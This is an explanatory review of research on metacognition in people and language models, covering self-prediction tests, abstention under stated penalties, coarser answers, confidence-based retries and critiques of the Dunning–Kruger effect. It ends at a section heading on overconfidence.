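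The questions came from a science exam and a set of obscure facts, and Ackerman had already tested each model on them. To account for difficulty, the analysis controlled for topic, answer type, question length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After these controls, many models still tended to answer the questions they had got right before and delegate the others. The highest correlation across 17 models was 0.3. Decisions were more closely linked to how widely a model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. The effect shrank but generally remained when the model output only its decision, so writing an answer can't fully explain it.

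The models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked, sometimes wrongly. Several delegated questions with numeric answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than its better player alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

These controls exclude much of what makes a question look hard to people, but not what makes it hard for language models in general. A fact that rarely appears in training text may be difficult for every model without looking difficult. A further control would be how many of the other models got the question right, which the existing data could supply because Ackerman tested the models on the same question sets. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on the game also improved the match between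 its stated confidence and its uncertainty over the answer options. This result has the same gap, because other models may be uncertain about the same questions.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has already answered, but not the answer it gave. It is told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. In the control, it is told only that the answer was lost. After allowing for changes in the control, the best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both multiple-choice sets in ways that random choice, picking implausible options or added noise couldn't explain.

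A question's difficulty for models in general doesn't indicate which option a particular model chose, but preferences that models share might. A model that avoids the answer most models would give will often avoid its own. To exclude this explanation, a tester would have to check whether the model avoids its own earlier answer more than it avoids another model's.

### Comparing self-prediction with prediction by another model

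Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained another model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new sets of questions. Neither could reason in writing before predicting. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.

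This design deals with shared information better than Ackerman's games because the other model can use the same questions and training examples. But Binder and colleagues tested predictions of what a model would answer, not of whether the answer would be right, and the method failed on more complex tasks. As Singh and colleagues point out, the model may run the computation that produces its answer and read the feature off the result. That would be privileged access without a separate representation of its own state. The reasoning models did the same thing visibly with mathematics problems.

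The choice of comparison model also matters, because a model may predict itself better than an unrelated model can, yet no better than a closely related one could. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language (2025)* controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are and finds no evidence of introspection.

Studies of correctness itself also give less support to self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models (2025)*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to judge whether their own and each other's exam answers were right. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness (2026)* provides some contrary evidence about behaviour. It reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer does.

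Singh and colleagues apply a stricter control in their review of introspection tests. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict such labels equally well from the input text alone. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the score from always choosing the most common label. A tester can use the same control for feelings of knowing by checking whether a classifier that reads only the question predicts the model's success as well as the model's judgement does. Singh and colleagues did not test judgements of correctness, so their review weakens the claim that models introspect but does not settle whether these judgements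 rely on introspection.

### The questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) come closest so far to a decisive test in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's internal states as it read the question or another model's. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion weights. On complete test sets, a model's own states gave little or no consistent advantage. But on about 80% of factual questions, the two models were either both right or both wrong, so the other model's states could predict success without any information about the model being tested.

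On the factual questions where two models had opposite results, a model's own states predicted its success better in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was small. When the researchers added a larger model for comparison, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC for the three original models, and two of the nine differences were no longer statistically significant. There was no advantage in mathematics.

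Choosing only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong probably exaggerates the advantage of a model's own states, because any information the other model's states hold about that model's success will lead to wrong predictions. But this wouldn't happen if the states held only information about the question. The advantage also appeared for all three models, so it can't be explained just by one model representing questions better. This is good evidence that models hold some information specific to their own factual knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues did not ask the models for judgements, so we don't know from this work whether a model can use that information when asked what it knows.

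A tester could check this by inventing facts and teaching half of them to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy, while making all the names and questions equally familiar to both. She would then ask each copy to say, without writing out any reasoning, which questions it could answer. Because the copies start out identical and differ only in the facts they learned, the general difficulty of the questions can't explain a difference between their judgements. The judgements are about the answerer if each copy's judgements predict its own results better than the other copy's judgements do, and about the question if they predict both copies' results equally well.

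## Letting the answerer withhold an answer or give a coarser one

A witness who swears to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth takes on two conflicting aims. She will get some things wrong if she reports everything that comes to mind, but she will leave out things she knows if she reports only what she is sure of. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) studied how people handle this conflict when they have report option, the freedom to withhold an answer.

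Researchers can score a person's report in two ways. Quantity is the share of all the questions that the person answers correctly, and accuracy is the share of the person's answers that are correct. Suppose five people were present at a crime and a witness names three of them. Her quantity is 60% and her accuracy is 100%. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her quantity stays at 60% but her accuracy falls to 75%. The two scores are always equal when a person has to answer every question, so they can differ only if the experimenter lets the person skip questions.

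### The decision to report

Koriat and Goldsmith's model has four steps.

1. The person retrieves the best candidate answer she can find.
2. She estimates the probability that it is right.
3. She sets a report criterion, the lowest probability at which she is willing to answer. It depends on what a right answer earns and what a wrong one costs.
4. She gives the answer if her estimate reaches the criterion and withholds it otherwise.

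The best criterion follows from the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and silence scores zero. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score from giving it is

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero when p > c/(1 + c). She should therefore answer when her confidence exceeds 0.50 if c is 1, 0.75 if c is 3, and 0.91 if c is 10.

For example, suppose a woman has candidate answers to six questions, and her confidence in them is 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.20. The first four answers are right and the last two are wrong.

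| She answers if her confidence exceeds | Answers given | Right | Quantity | Accuracy | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (she answers everything) | 6 | 4 | 67% | 67% | 2 | −2 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4 | 67% | 80% | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 17% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Raising the criterion from 0.50 to 0.75 makes the answerer withhold two right answers and one wrong one. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses three points, but not if it loses one.

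The rule works only if her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose someone shuffled her six confidence ratings at random among the answers. With a criterion of 0.75, she would still give two answers, but on average only 67% of them would be right, the same percentage as if she had answered everything. Her quantity would fall to 22%, and with c at 3 she would lose 0.67 points on average, so she would do better to withhold every answer.

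Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern in simulations where half of a person's candidate answers were right. When her confidence was well calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, raising the criterion increased accuracy steadily. Quantity fell slowly at first and then faster, because the first answers she withheld were mostly wrong. When she always knew for certain whether an answer was right, she reached perfect accuracy without losing any right answers. When her confidence was unrelated to correctness, withholding answers reduced quantity without improving accuracy.

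### Forced answers followed by free ones

To test the model on people, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions. Some had to recall the answers and others chose from five options. The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the probability that each answer was right. They then retook the same test and could skip questions.

In the second phase, one group gained one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, but only on 15 questions drawn at random. The other group lost ten shekels for each wrong answer, and all of their answers counted. Nobody had to pay if their losses exceeded their gains, which may have weakened the effect of the larger penalty.

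| Test | Right when forced | Quantity, 1-shekel penalty | Accuracy, 1-shekel penalty | Quantity, 10-shekel penalty | Accuracy, 10-shekel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.7% | 38.0% | 76.4% | 38.5% | 88.1% |
| Multiple choice | 63.5% | 47.3% | 84.4% | 43.6% | 91.1% |

With the small penalty, the freedom to skip raised the accuracy of recall by about 30 percentage points and lowered quantity by about 9. The students who faced the larger penalty had known more answers in the first phase, which masked a further loss of quantity. After adjusting for this difference, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. Quantity therefore fell more for each point of accuracy gained than it had with the small penalty, as in the simulations.

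Students changed only 1.1% of their answers between the phases, so they became more accurate by leaving answers out rather than by finding better ones.

The two phases also let an experimenter measure each part of the process separately.

- Memory is the share of answers that are right when the person has to answer everything.
- Monitoring is how well her confidence separates those right answers from the wrong ones. Gamma averaged 0.87 for recall and 0.68 for multiple choice.
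- Control is how closely her choice to answer follows her confidence. Here gamma averaged 0.97 and 0.93, so students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified.
- The report criterion is the confidence level that best divides the answers she gave from those she withheld. It averaged 0.61 with the small penalty and 0.84 with the large one, compared with the ideal values of 0.50 and 0.91.

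A threshold at the estimated criterion reproduced 92% of the students' decisions. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because a student's true criterion could lie anywhere between the estimated rating and the next lower rating the student used.

### The same rule with misleading questions

In a second experiment, 30 students answered 90 questions under the small penalty. Some questions were ordinary and others were misleading. For example, when asked who composed the "Unfinished Symphony", many people confidently name Mozart or Beethoven instead of Schubert.

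| | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma between confidence and correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Estimated report criterion | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Right when forced | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| Quantity when free | 22.3% | 7.6% |
| Accuracy when free | 75.0% | 21.0% |

Students used about the same criterion for deciding whether to answer ordinary and misleading questions, but it protected them from losses only on the ordinary ones. They needed 50% accuracy to break even and fell short of that on the misleading questions, where they would have earned more on average by not answering.

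The misleading questions were also harder, which could explain part of the difference. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore mixed some ordinary questions with very hard ones to make a set on which students were right 11.2% of the time when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, their accuracy on this set rose to 63.0%, three times their accuracy on the misleading questions. A test that required every answer would have shown almost no difference between the two sets.

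Students who had to answer everything first later used a higher criterion (0.75) than those who could skip questions from the start (0.56), although the difference was reliable only for the misleading questions. Experimenters should therefore vary the order of the phases.

### Choosing how precise to be

A person who is unsure of a date can also give a decade instead of a year. Yaniv and Foster (1995) described this choice of grain size as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, because a coarser answer is more likely to be right but gives less information.

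*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) extended the report criterion to the choice of how precise an answer to give, and found that people make this choice strategically. In its model, a person gives the most precise answer in which she has enough confidence. For example, a man who isn't confident enough that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 might say that it opened in the 1860s.

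| Possible answer | His confidence |
|---|---|
| 1869 | 0.30 |
| The late 1860s | 0.65 |
| The 1860s | 0.80 |
| The nineteenth century | 0.99 |

He says "the late 1860s" if his criterion is 0.60 and "the 1860s" if it is 0.75. With report option alone, he could only give the exact year or withhold an answer, so he would stay silent in both cases, although he knows something useful.

Under this model, people who know very little would give answers so coarse that they hardly address the question. If the man had a confidence of only 0.25 in his best guess at the decade, for example, he would say "the nineteenth century". Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, therefore added a second criterion, a minimum level of informativeness. When no answer meets both criteria, people may give a precise answer they do not trust rather than one too coarse to be informative,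 partly because of what listeners expect from an answer.

People therefore sometimes give precise answers without being confident in them. A tester who lets people choose how precisely to answer still needs a confidence rating for each answer.

When an answer is a name or place, a person can't widen a numerical range, but she can offer several alternatives. Luna, Higham and Martin-Luengo (2011) studied this "plurality option", in which a person controls how many alternatives her answer contains, in *Regulation of Memory Accuracy with Multiple Answers*. Someone unsure who composed the symphony could say "Schubert or Beethoven".

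Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005) point out in *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time* that people often remember the gist of an event after losing the details, so coarse answers become more useful to them as time passes. Facts in a language model's weights do not fade, but a model can still be unsure of the details.

### Stating the penalty to a language model

Most tests of language models give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". This makes c zero in the formula above, so the best policy is to guess every time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing.

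One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. In the version tested, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns t, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. Setting t to 0.75 leads to the same decisions as deducting 3 for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. Four frontier models tested this way abstained more often as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored worse than a program that never answered.

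The stated rule gives the model an incentive, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the rule does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. A tester can adapt Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure to find out whether the model misjudges that chance or fails to follow the rule.

1. Require an answer to every question and mark the answers.
2. In a separate context, show the model each question with its answer and ask how likely the answer is to be right.
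3. In fresh contexts, ask the questions again with a stated penalty and let the model abstain. Repeat this with several penalties, changing nothing else in the wording.
4. For each penalty, find the confidence level that best divides the answers the model gave from those it withheld, and compare it with c/(1 + c).
5. Check whether the model gives the same answers as in the first step. People nearly always did, but a model may change its answer when the prompt changes.

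In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) ran a similar study on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and on eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion. The main comparison used 500 trivia questions. Some prompts stated only Kalai and colleagues' rule. Others also told the model to reply with either its answer alone or "I abstain". The table gives the share of questions on which the models abstained.

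| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With reply line, t = 0.5 | With reply line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The reply line changed the models' behaviour far more than the threshold did. The models abstained almost equally often at every threshold, so the rise in abstention to over 90% does not show that they were following the rule.

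A model could still be following the rule if it estimated that its chance of being right was below 50% on nearly every question. That can't explain the results for the prompts without the reply line, where the 12 versions abstained less as the threshold rose. On average, their decisions on 13.5% of questions also changed in a way that no fixed estimate can explain, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. Moon could not rule out that stating a different threshold changed the estimate itself.

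Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether they would give it. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (applying it perfectly). Poor monitoring therefore can't fully explain their failure, because the prompt supplied the probability. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions. Even so, raising the threshold hardly affected how often they withheld their own answers.

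These models were fairly small. Larger ones respond more to a stated threshold but don't follow it exactly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain on four-option questions when their confidence fell below a stated level. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. A random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that applied the rule with sensible confidence estimates would have answered every question.

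The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings and chose one that made the model abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The model's abstention rate therefore depends partly on how hard the tester searches for a prompt that works. A tester should report how the model's decisions change with the threshold under each of several wordings.

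The researcher also has to decide what counts as an abstention. Without the reply line, many of the replies that Moon's automatic marker counted as abstentions did not openly decline to answer. A second marker that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost none in three of the four model families.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model has useful confidence but does not act on it, a separate program can decide whether to give an answer. Moon did this with P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Moon first adjusted these values to match how often the answers were right, then kept only the answers whose adjusted value exceeded the threshold. The next table compares this program with the models' own decisions under the reply line. The last column gives the average score under Kalai and colleagues' scoring,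 minus the score for never answering.

| Threshold | Who decides | Questions answered | Accuracy | Score above silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Model | 7% | 82% | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | Program | 46% | 71% | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | Model | 9% | 84% | 0.008 |
| 0.75 | Program | 17% | 82% | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | Model | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | Program | 4% | 89% | 0.001 |

As the threshold rises, the program gives fewer but more accurate answers, the same trade-off seen in people. Its advantage over the model's own decisions was large at a threshold of 0.5, uncertain at 0.75 and very small at 0.9.

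The adjustment also used marked answers from the same set of questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about less popular subjects, the program answered too many questions at 0.75 and scored worse than if it had answered none. Confidence that is well calibrated on one set of questions can lead to bad decisions about whether to answer those in another.

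Training a model to decide for itself whether to answer has had mixed results. Park and colleagues' training improved the choice between answering and saying "I don't know", but they did not state any stakes. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds as well. It answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although raising the threshold should never produce more answers. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 90%. It also chose which questions to answer no better than a method based on which questions other models could answer, so it had probably learned which questions are generally hard.

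The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, though Moon ran it only once. At 0.75, a threshold it had not been trained on, the model scored higher than it would have by withholding every answer. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained separately for each penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high. Training can therefore teach a model to be cautious at particular stakes, but Moon's results give less reason to expect the model to adjust to any stakes a user states.

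### Coarser answers from language models

A model that abstains on a question about a date may still be able to give the correct decade, just as a person might. A 2024 method called DRAG sampled several answers from a model and combined them into one coarser answer. For example, if the samples were "March 1869", "November 1869" and "June 1869", the coarser answer would be "1869", because only the month differs.

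*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) instead trains the model to answer directly at the right level of detail. The researchers choose that level for each question based on how well sampled answers agree. They check correctness separately against outside references, because a model can give the same wrong answer consistently.

If the tester counts "the nineteenth century" and "1869" as equally correct, a model can earn full marks by always being vague. She could instead give more points for more precise answers, or report accuracy separately at each level of detail. She also needs to know how often a coarse answer would be right by chance, as with guesses at the first letter of a missing word.

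### Trusting, retrying or combining answers

A model can also retry a difficult problem. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (May 2026) describes a control system that uses two of the model's judgements to decide when to retry. The paper calls the second a judgement of learning, but the model gives it after answering, so it is a confidence judgement.

1. The model rates its feeling of knowing before it attempts the problem.
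2. It solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer.
3. A small classifier, trained on 100 other problems, uses both ratings to decide whether to trust the answer.
4. If it does not, the model tries again, up to four times in all. It sees its earlier answers, its confidence in them and its reasons for that confidence, but not its earlier working.
5. If there are several attempts, a final step compares their reasoning and chooses one answer. This step does not see the confidence ratings.

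The system hides the confidence ratings from the final step because they barely differ between attempts at the same problem. Their typical spread was 0.048 within a problem and 0.270 between problems. The ratings could therefore help decide which problems needed more work, but not which attempt was best.

The researchers tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning.

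| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its answer) | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, combined by a model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Control system | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The system was more accurate than making four attempts every time and cost about half as much. But it also differs from the other methods in what it shows the model before each new attempt, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the model's judgements.

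A smaller test on 100 problems checked this by retrying at random, with the same average number of attempts as the full system. Accuracy was 47.0% with the full system, 45.7% with random retries and 44.0% with a single attempt. The 95% interval for the full system runs from 37% to 57%, so the test is too small to show that the judgements helped. Repeating the random-retry condition on all 1,859 problems would be a much better test.

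How well the method works also depends on the model. Of the nine models the researchers examined, only Sonnet 4.6 gave ratings that were both informative and well calibrated by their standards. Gemini 3 Flash's feeling of knowing had a higher AUROC (0.818), but its ratings were far from its actual success rate. The classifier corrected most of that error. Gemma 4's feeling of knowing had an AUROC of only 0.534, so it gave the classifier little useful information.

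For Sonnet 4.6, nearly all the improvement came from problems where its initial confidence was low or medium. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% in the low-confidence group and from 36% to 55% in the medium-confidence group. In the high-confidence group, the system made far fewer further attempts even though a third of the first answers were wrong, and accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

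## Testing whether weak performers overestimate themselves most

People can judge how they did on a whole test, not only on a single question. A student might estimate how many answers she got right, or how she ranks among her classmates. Students who score badly tend to overestimate their results far more than students who score well, a pattern psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. The same pattern can appear when everyone judges themselves equally badly, or even when everyone knows their own skill perfectly. So it doesn't by itself show that the incompetent can't see how incompetent they are, though many people think it does. Researchers who look for the effect in language models face the same difficulty.

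### Four tests and a short lesson

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reports four studies of students at Cornell University. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. Each student then estimated their percentile, the percentage of their peers they would outperform. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th.

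The other three studies used tests with definite right answers.

| Test | Students | Lowest quarter: actual percentile | Lowest quarter: estimated | Highest quarter: actual percentile | Highest quarter: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

Students in the lowest quarter also overestimated their scores. On average, they thought they got 14.2 of the 20 reasoning questions right but got 9.6, and they thought they got 12.9 of the 20 grammar questions right but got 9.2. However, on all three tests their average percentile estimate was lower than that of the highest quarter, by 6 to 26 points.

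Kruger and Dunning explain this pattern by arguing that the skill needed to give a right answer is often the same skill needed to recognise one. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will write a faulty sentence and see nothing wrong with it when she checks. Missing the mistake doesn't have to make her overestimate her score, since she could be unsure how she did. But people usually choose the answer that seems best to them, so if they notice no mistakes they assume they did well. Later researchers call this the dual-burden account, because a lack of skill both causes errors and keeps people from noticing them.

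Kruger and Dunning did not expect weak performers to overestimate themselves in every field. A golfer can know a great deal about the game and still play badly, and her knowledge lets her recognize her bad shots. People also need to know enough to produce a plausible answer before they will overestimate themselves. Few people think they can translate Slovenian proverbs, for example, because most don't know any Slovenian.

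The dual-burden account predicts that weak students will also be poor judges of other people's work. A few weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning had the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of students mark five other students' tests. The correlation between the marks they gave and the real scores averaged 0.37 for the lowest quarter and 0.66 for the highest. After seeing these tests, the highest quarter raised their estimates of their own rank, but the lowest quarter did not lower theirs. Kruger and Dunning conclude that the best students had underestimated their rank because they assumed others had done equally well.

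The account also predicts that weak students will notice their errors once they learn the skill. The card problems tested this. Each showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if the card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other". Students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule (here, A and 4). After the test, half the students had a ten-minute lesson on solving such problems and the other half did an unrelated task. All the students then marked each of their own answers right or wrong and estimated their results again. The table shows results for the lowest quarter, who had solved an average of 0.3 of the ten problems.

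| Lowest quarter | Estimated number right, before and after | Estimated percentile on the test, before and after | Own answers judged correctly, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the lesson (19 students) | 5.3 → 1.0 | 51 → 32 | 9.3 |
| Did the unrelated task (18 students) | 5.8 → 6.3 | 55 → about the same | 3.5 |

This is good evidence that students who don't know how to solve a problem can't see that they got it wrong, but weaker evidence that poor monitoring explains who overestimates and by how much. Kruger and Dunning measured monitoring by counting how many of a student's ten answers she correctly judged to be right or wrong. They found that low monitoring scores went with overestimation even when they held test performance constant. But if a student has no right answers, her overestimate and her monitoring score always add up to ten. If she marks six answers as right, she has overestimated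 by six and judged four correctly. The two measures therefore had to be linked among students who solved almost nothing.

### The same guess from everyone

Suppose that every student, whatever her score, guesses that she is at the 65th percentile.

| Quarter | Average actual percentile | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
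| Highest | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

The lowest quarter overestimate the most and the highest quarter underestimate, even though everyone has the same insight. The real errors were close to these. In the reasoning study, the lowest quarter overestimated their percentile by 50 points and the highest quarter underestimated theirs by 18. In the grammar study, the figures were 51 and 19. Scientific American points out that the overestimate looks much larger when students are compared with other students than when their estimates are compared with their own scores.

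It is plausible that people's shared guess would be above 50, because most people rate themselves above average, a tendency called the better-than-average effect. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) cites a survey in which 42% of engineers placed their work in the top 5%, and another in which 94% of college professors rated themselves above average. On tasks they find very hard, people can instead rate themselves below average. If everyone guessed the 35th percentile, the top quarter would have the larger error, underestimating themselves by 52.5 points on average, while the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by 22.5.

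Real students' guesses do vary, and are loosely related to their scores. In the joke study, the correlation was 0.39. Because the relationship is loose, students with extreme scores tend to give less extreme estimates, which is an example of regression to the mean. A straight line can describe both effects:

expected estimate = m + b × (actual percentile − 50).

Here m is the average estimate and b is how much the estimate rises for each percentile point of real performance. If m is 65 and b is 0.2, the lowest quarter's average estimate is 57.5, 45 points too high, and the highest quarter's is 72.5, 15 points too low. Krueger and Mueller proposed this combination of regression and a general upward bias in 2002, and Burson and colleagues developed it in 2006 as the noise-plus-bias model. Nuhfer and colleagues produced similar graphs from simulated random numbers.

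Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection in 1999 and gave two main answers. One was that regression alone should produce equal errors at both ends, but the lowest quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the highest quarter's. This rules out regression alone, but not regression combined with a general tendency to overestimate. If everyone guessed the 72.5th percentile, the lowest quarter would be off by an average of 60 points and the highest by 15, a ratio of four.

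They also answered that regression can't explain why the lesson changed students' estimates. But regression has a strong effect only when estimates are loosely related to results, and the lesson strengthened that relationship at both ends of the scale. Students in the highest quarter who had the lesson raised their average estimate from the 78th percentile to the 87th, close to their real position. Both explanations therefore predict that the lesson would weaken the pattern. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* reports that dozens of studies have replicated the pattern and cites later work by Ehrlinger and colleagues (2008) as further evidence against the regression explanation.

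### Luck and the ends of the scale

Luck on the test can produce the pattern even among people who know their own skill perfectly. Suppose 400 students each have a 50% chance of getting any question right on a 20-question test. They know this, so each estimates a score of 10. By chance, about a quarter of them will score 8 or less, with an average of 7.1, and another quarter will score 12 or more, with an average of 12.9. On average, the low scorers will seem to have overestimated themselves by 2.9 questions, and the high scorers will seem to have underestimated themselves by the same amount.

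This happens because the same score determines both which group a student is in and how large her error is. An experimenter can prevent it by grouping people by their scores on one set of questions and measuring their errors on another. In this example, both groups would average ten on the second set and the errors would disappear. The errors in the 65th-percentile example would remain, because they come from real differences in performance.

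The limits of the scoring scale can also contribute to the finding that weak performers overestimate themselves most. On the card problems, students in the highest quarter all had perfect scores, so they could not overestimate them, while students in the lowest quarter had almost no right answers and so had little room to underestimate.

Magnus and Peresetsky argue that such limits explain the whole effect. They used data from 665 students in Moscow who predicted their mark out of 100 halfway through a statistics exam. Students earned a bonus mark if their prediction was within three marks of the result. In the simplest version of the model, each prediction equals the student's actual mark plus random noise, with predictions below 0 raised to 0 and those above 100 lowered to 100. Noise can therefore raise a weak student's prediction more than it can lower it.

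However, the limits have little effect unless the noise is very large. With the standard deviation of 12.5 marks that Magnus and Peresetsky estimated, the model gives an average prediction of 20.3 for students who score 20. When they made the limits more flexible, the model matched the average predictions almost perfectly, but this required a standard deviation of 29.6. That is more than twice the standard deviation of the actual differences between predictions and marks, which was 13.0. Limits can therefore account for some of the pattern near the ends of a scale, but the data don't support the claim that they account for all of it.

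### Tests that separate poor judgement from poor performance

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, designed a three-part experiment to remove the effect of luck and measure self-judgement directly. They analysed data from 151 students and graduates who solved puzzles by choosing the missing piece of a pattern from two options.

1. People solved 48 puzzles, which measured their skill.
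2. They solved another 90 and rated their confidence after each one, from 1 to 4.
3. They estimated how many of the 90 they had solved and how they ranked against others.

The researchers used the 90 puzzles to calculate errors and to measure how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Poor performers' confidence carried less information about which answers were right (a lower meta-d′), as one would expect of people who had less evidence about the puzzles to begin with. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which adjusts for the difficulty of the task, was unrelated to performance. Contrary to the popular image, poor performers were also less confident than good ones.

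Weak performers still overestimated themselves most, but this pattern came overwhelmingly from differences in performance rather than self-judgement. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the classic effect is a statistical artifact. In their earlier experiment on pointing at dots and remembering their positions, poor performers had less insight into their errors, but this contributed little to their overestimation.

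Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for two signs of poor judgement that regression and a general bias would not produce. If low scorers judge their own ability less accurately than high scorers do, their estimates should be more scattered around the line relating estimates to scores. The line should also bend, because estimates would follow real ability less closely at the low end than the high end. Magnus and Peresetsky report that these tests gave much less evidence of the effect in a sample from the general community than Kruger and Dunning had found. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reaches a similar conclusion for creative ability.

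Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) found more support for the original explanation. They repeated two of the 1999 studies with about 4,000 people and built on the Rasch model, which gives the probability of a right answer as

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Jansen and colleagues treated self-assessment as a reasonable inference, in which a person combines what she expected of herself with her impression of how many questions she answered correctly. Such a model can explain why weak performers overestimate themselves most in two ways. Everyone may rely heavily on similar expectations because their impressions are unreliable, or low performers may have less accurate impressions than high performers do. The results gave some support to the second explanation.

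Weak students usually overestimate their own results by more than strong students do. This difference is reliable, but its cause is disputed. Weak students also have less evidence for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But most of the difference would appear without any special failure of self-judgement, because people's estimates vary much less than their results do.

### Overconfidence in programming languages

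Kruger and Dunning compared people who took the same test. In studies of language models, "weak" may instead mean a model with low overall accuracy, a subject in which one model does badly, or a single question a model is unsure about.

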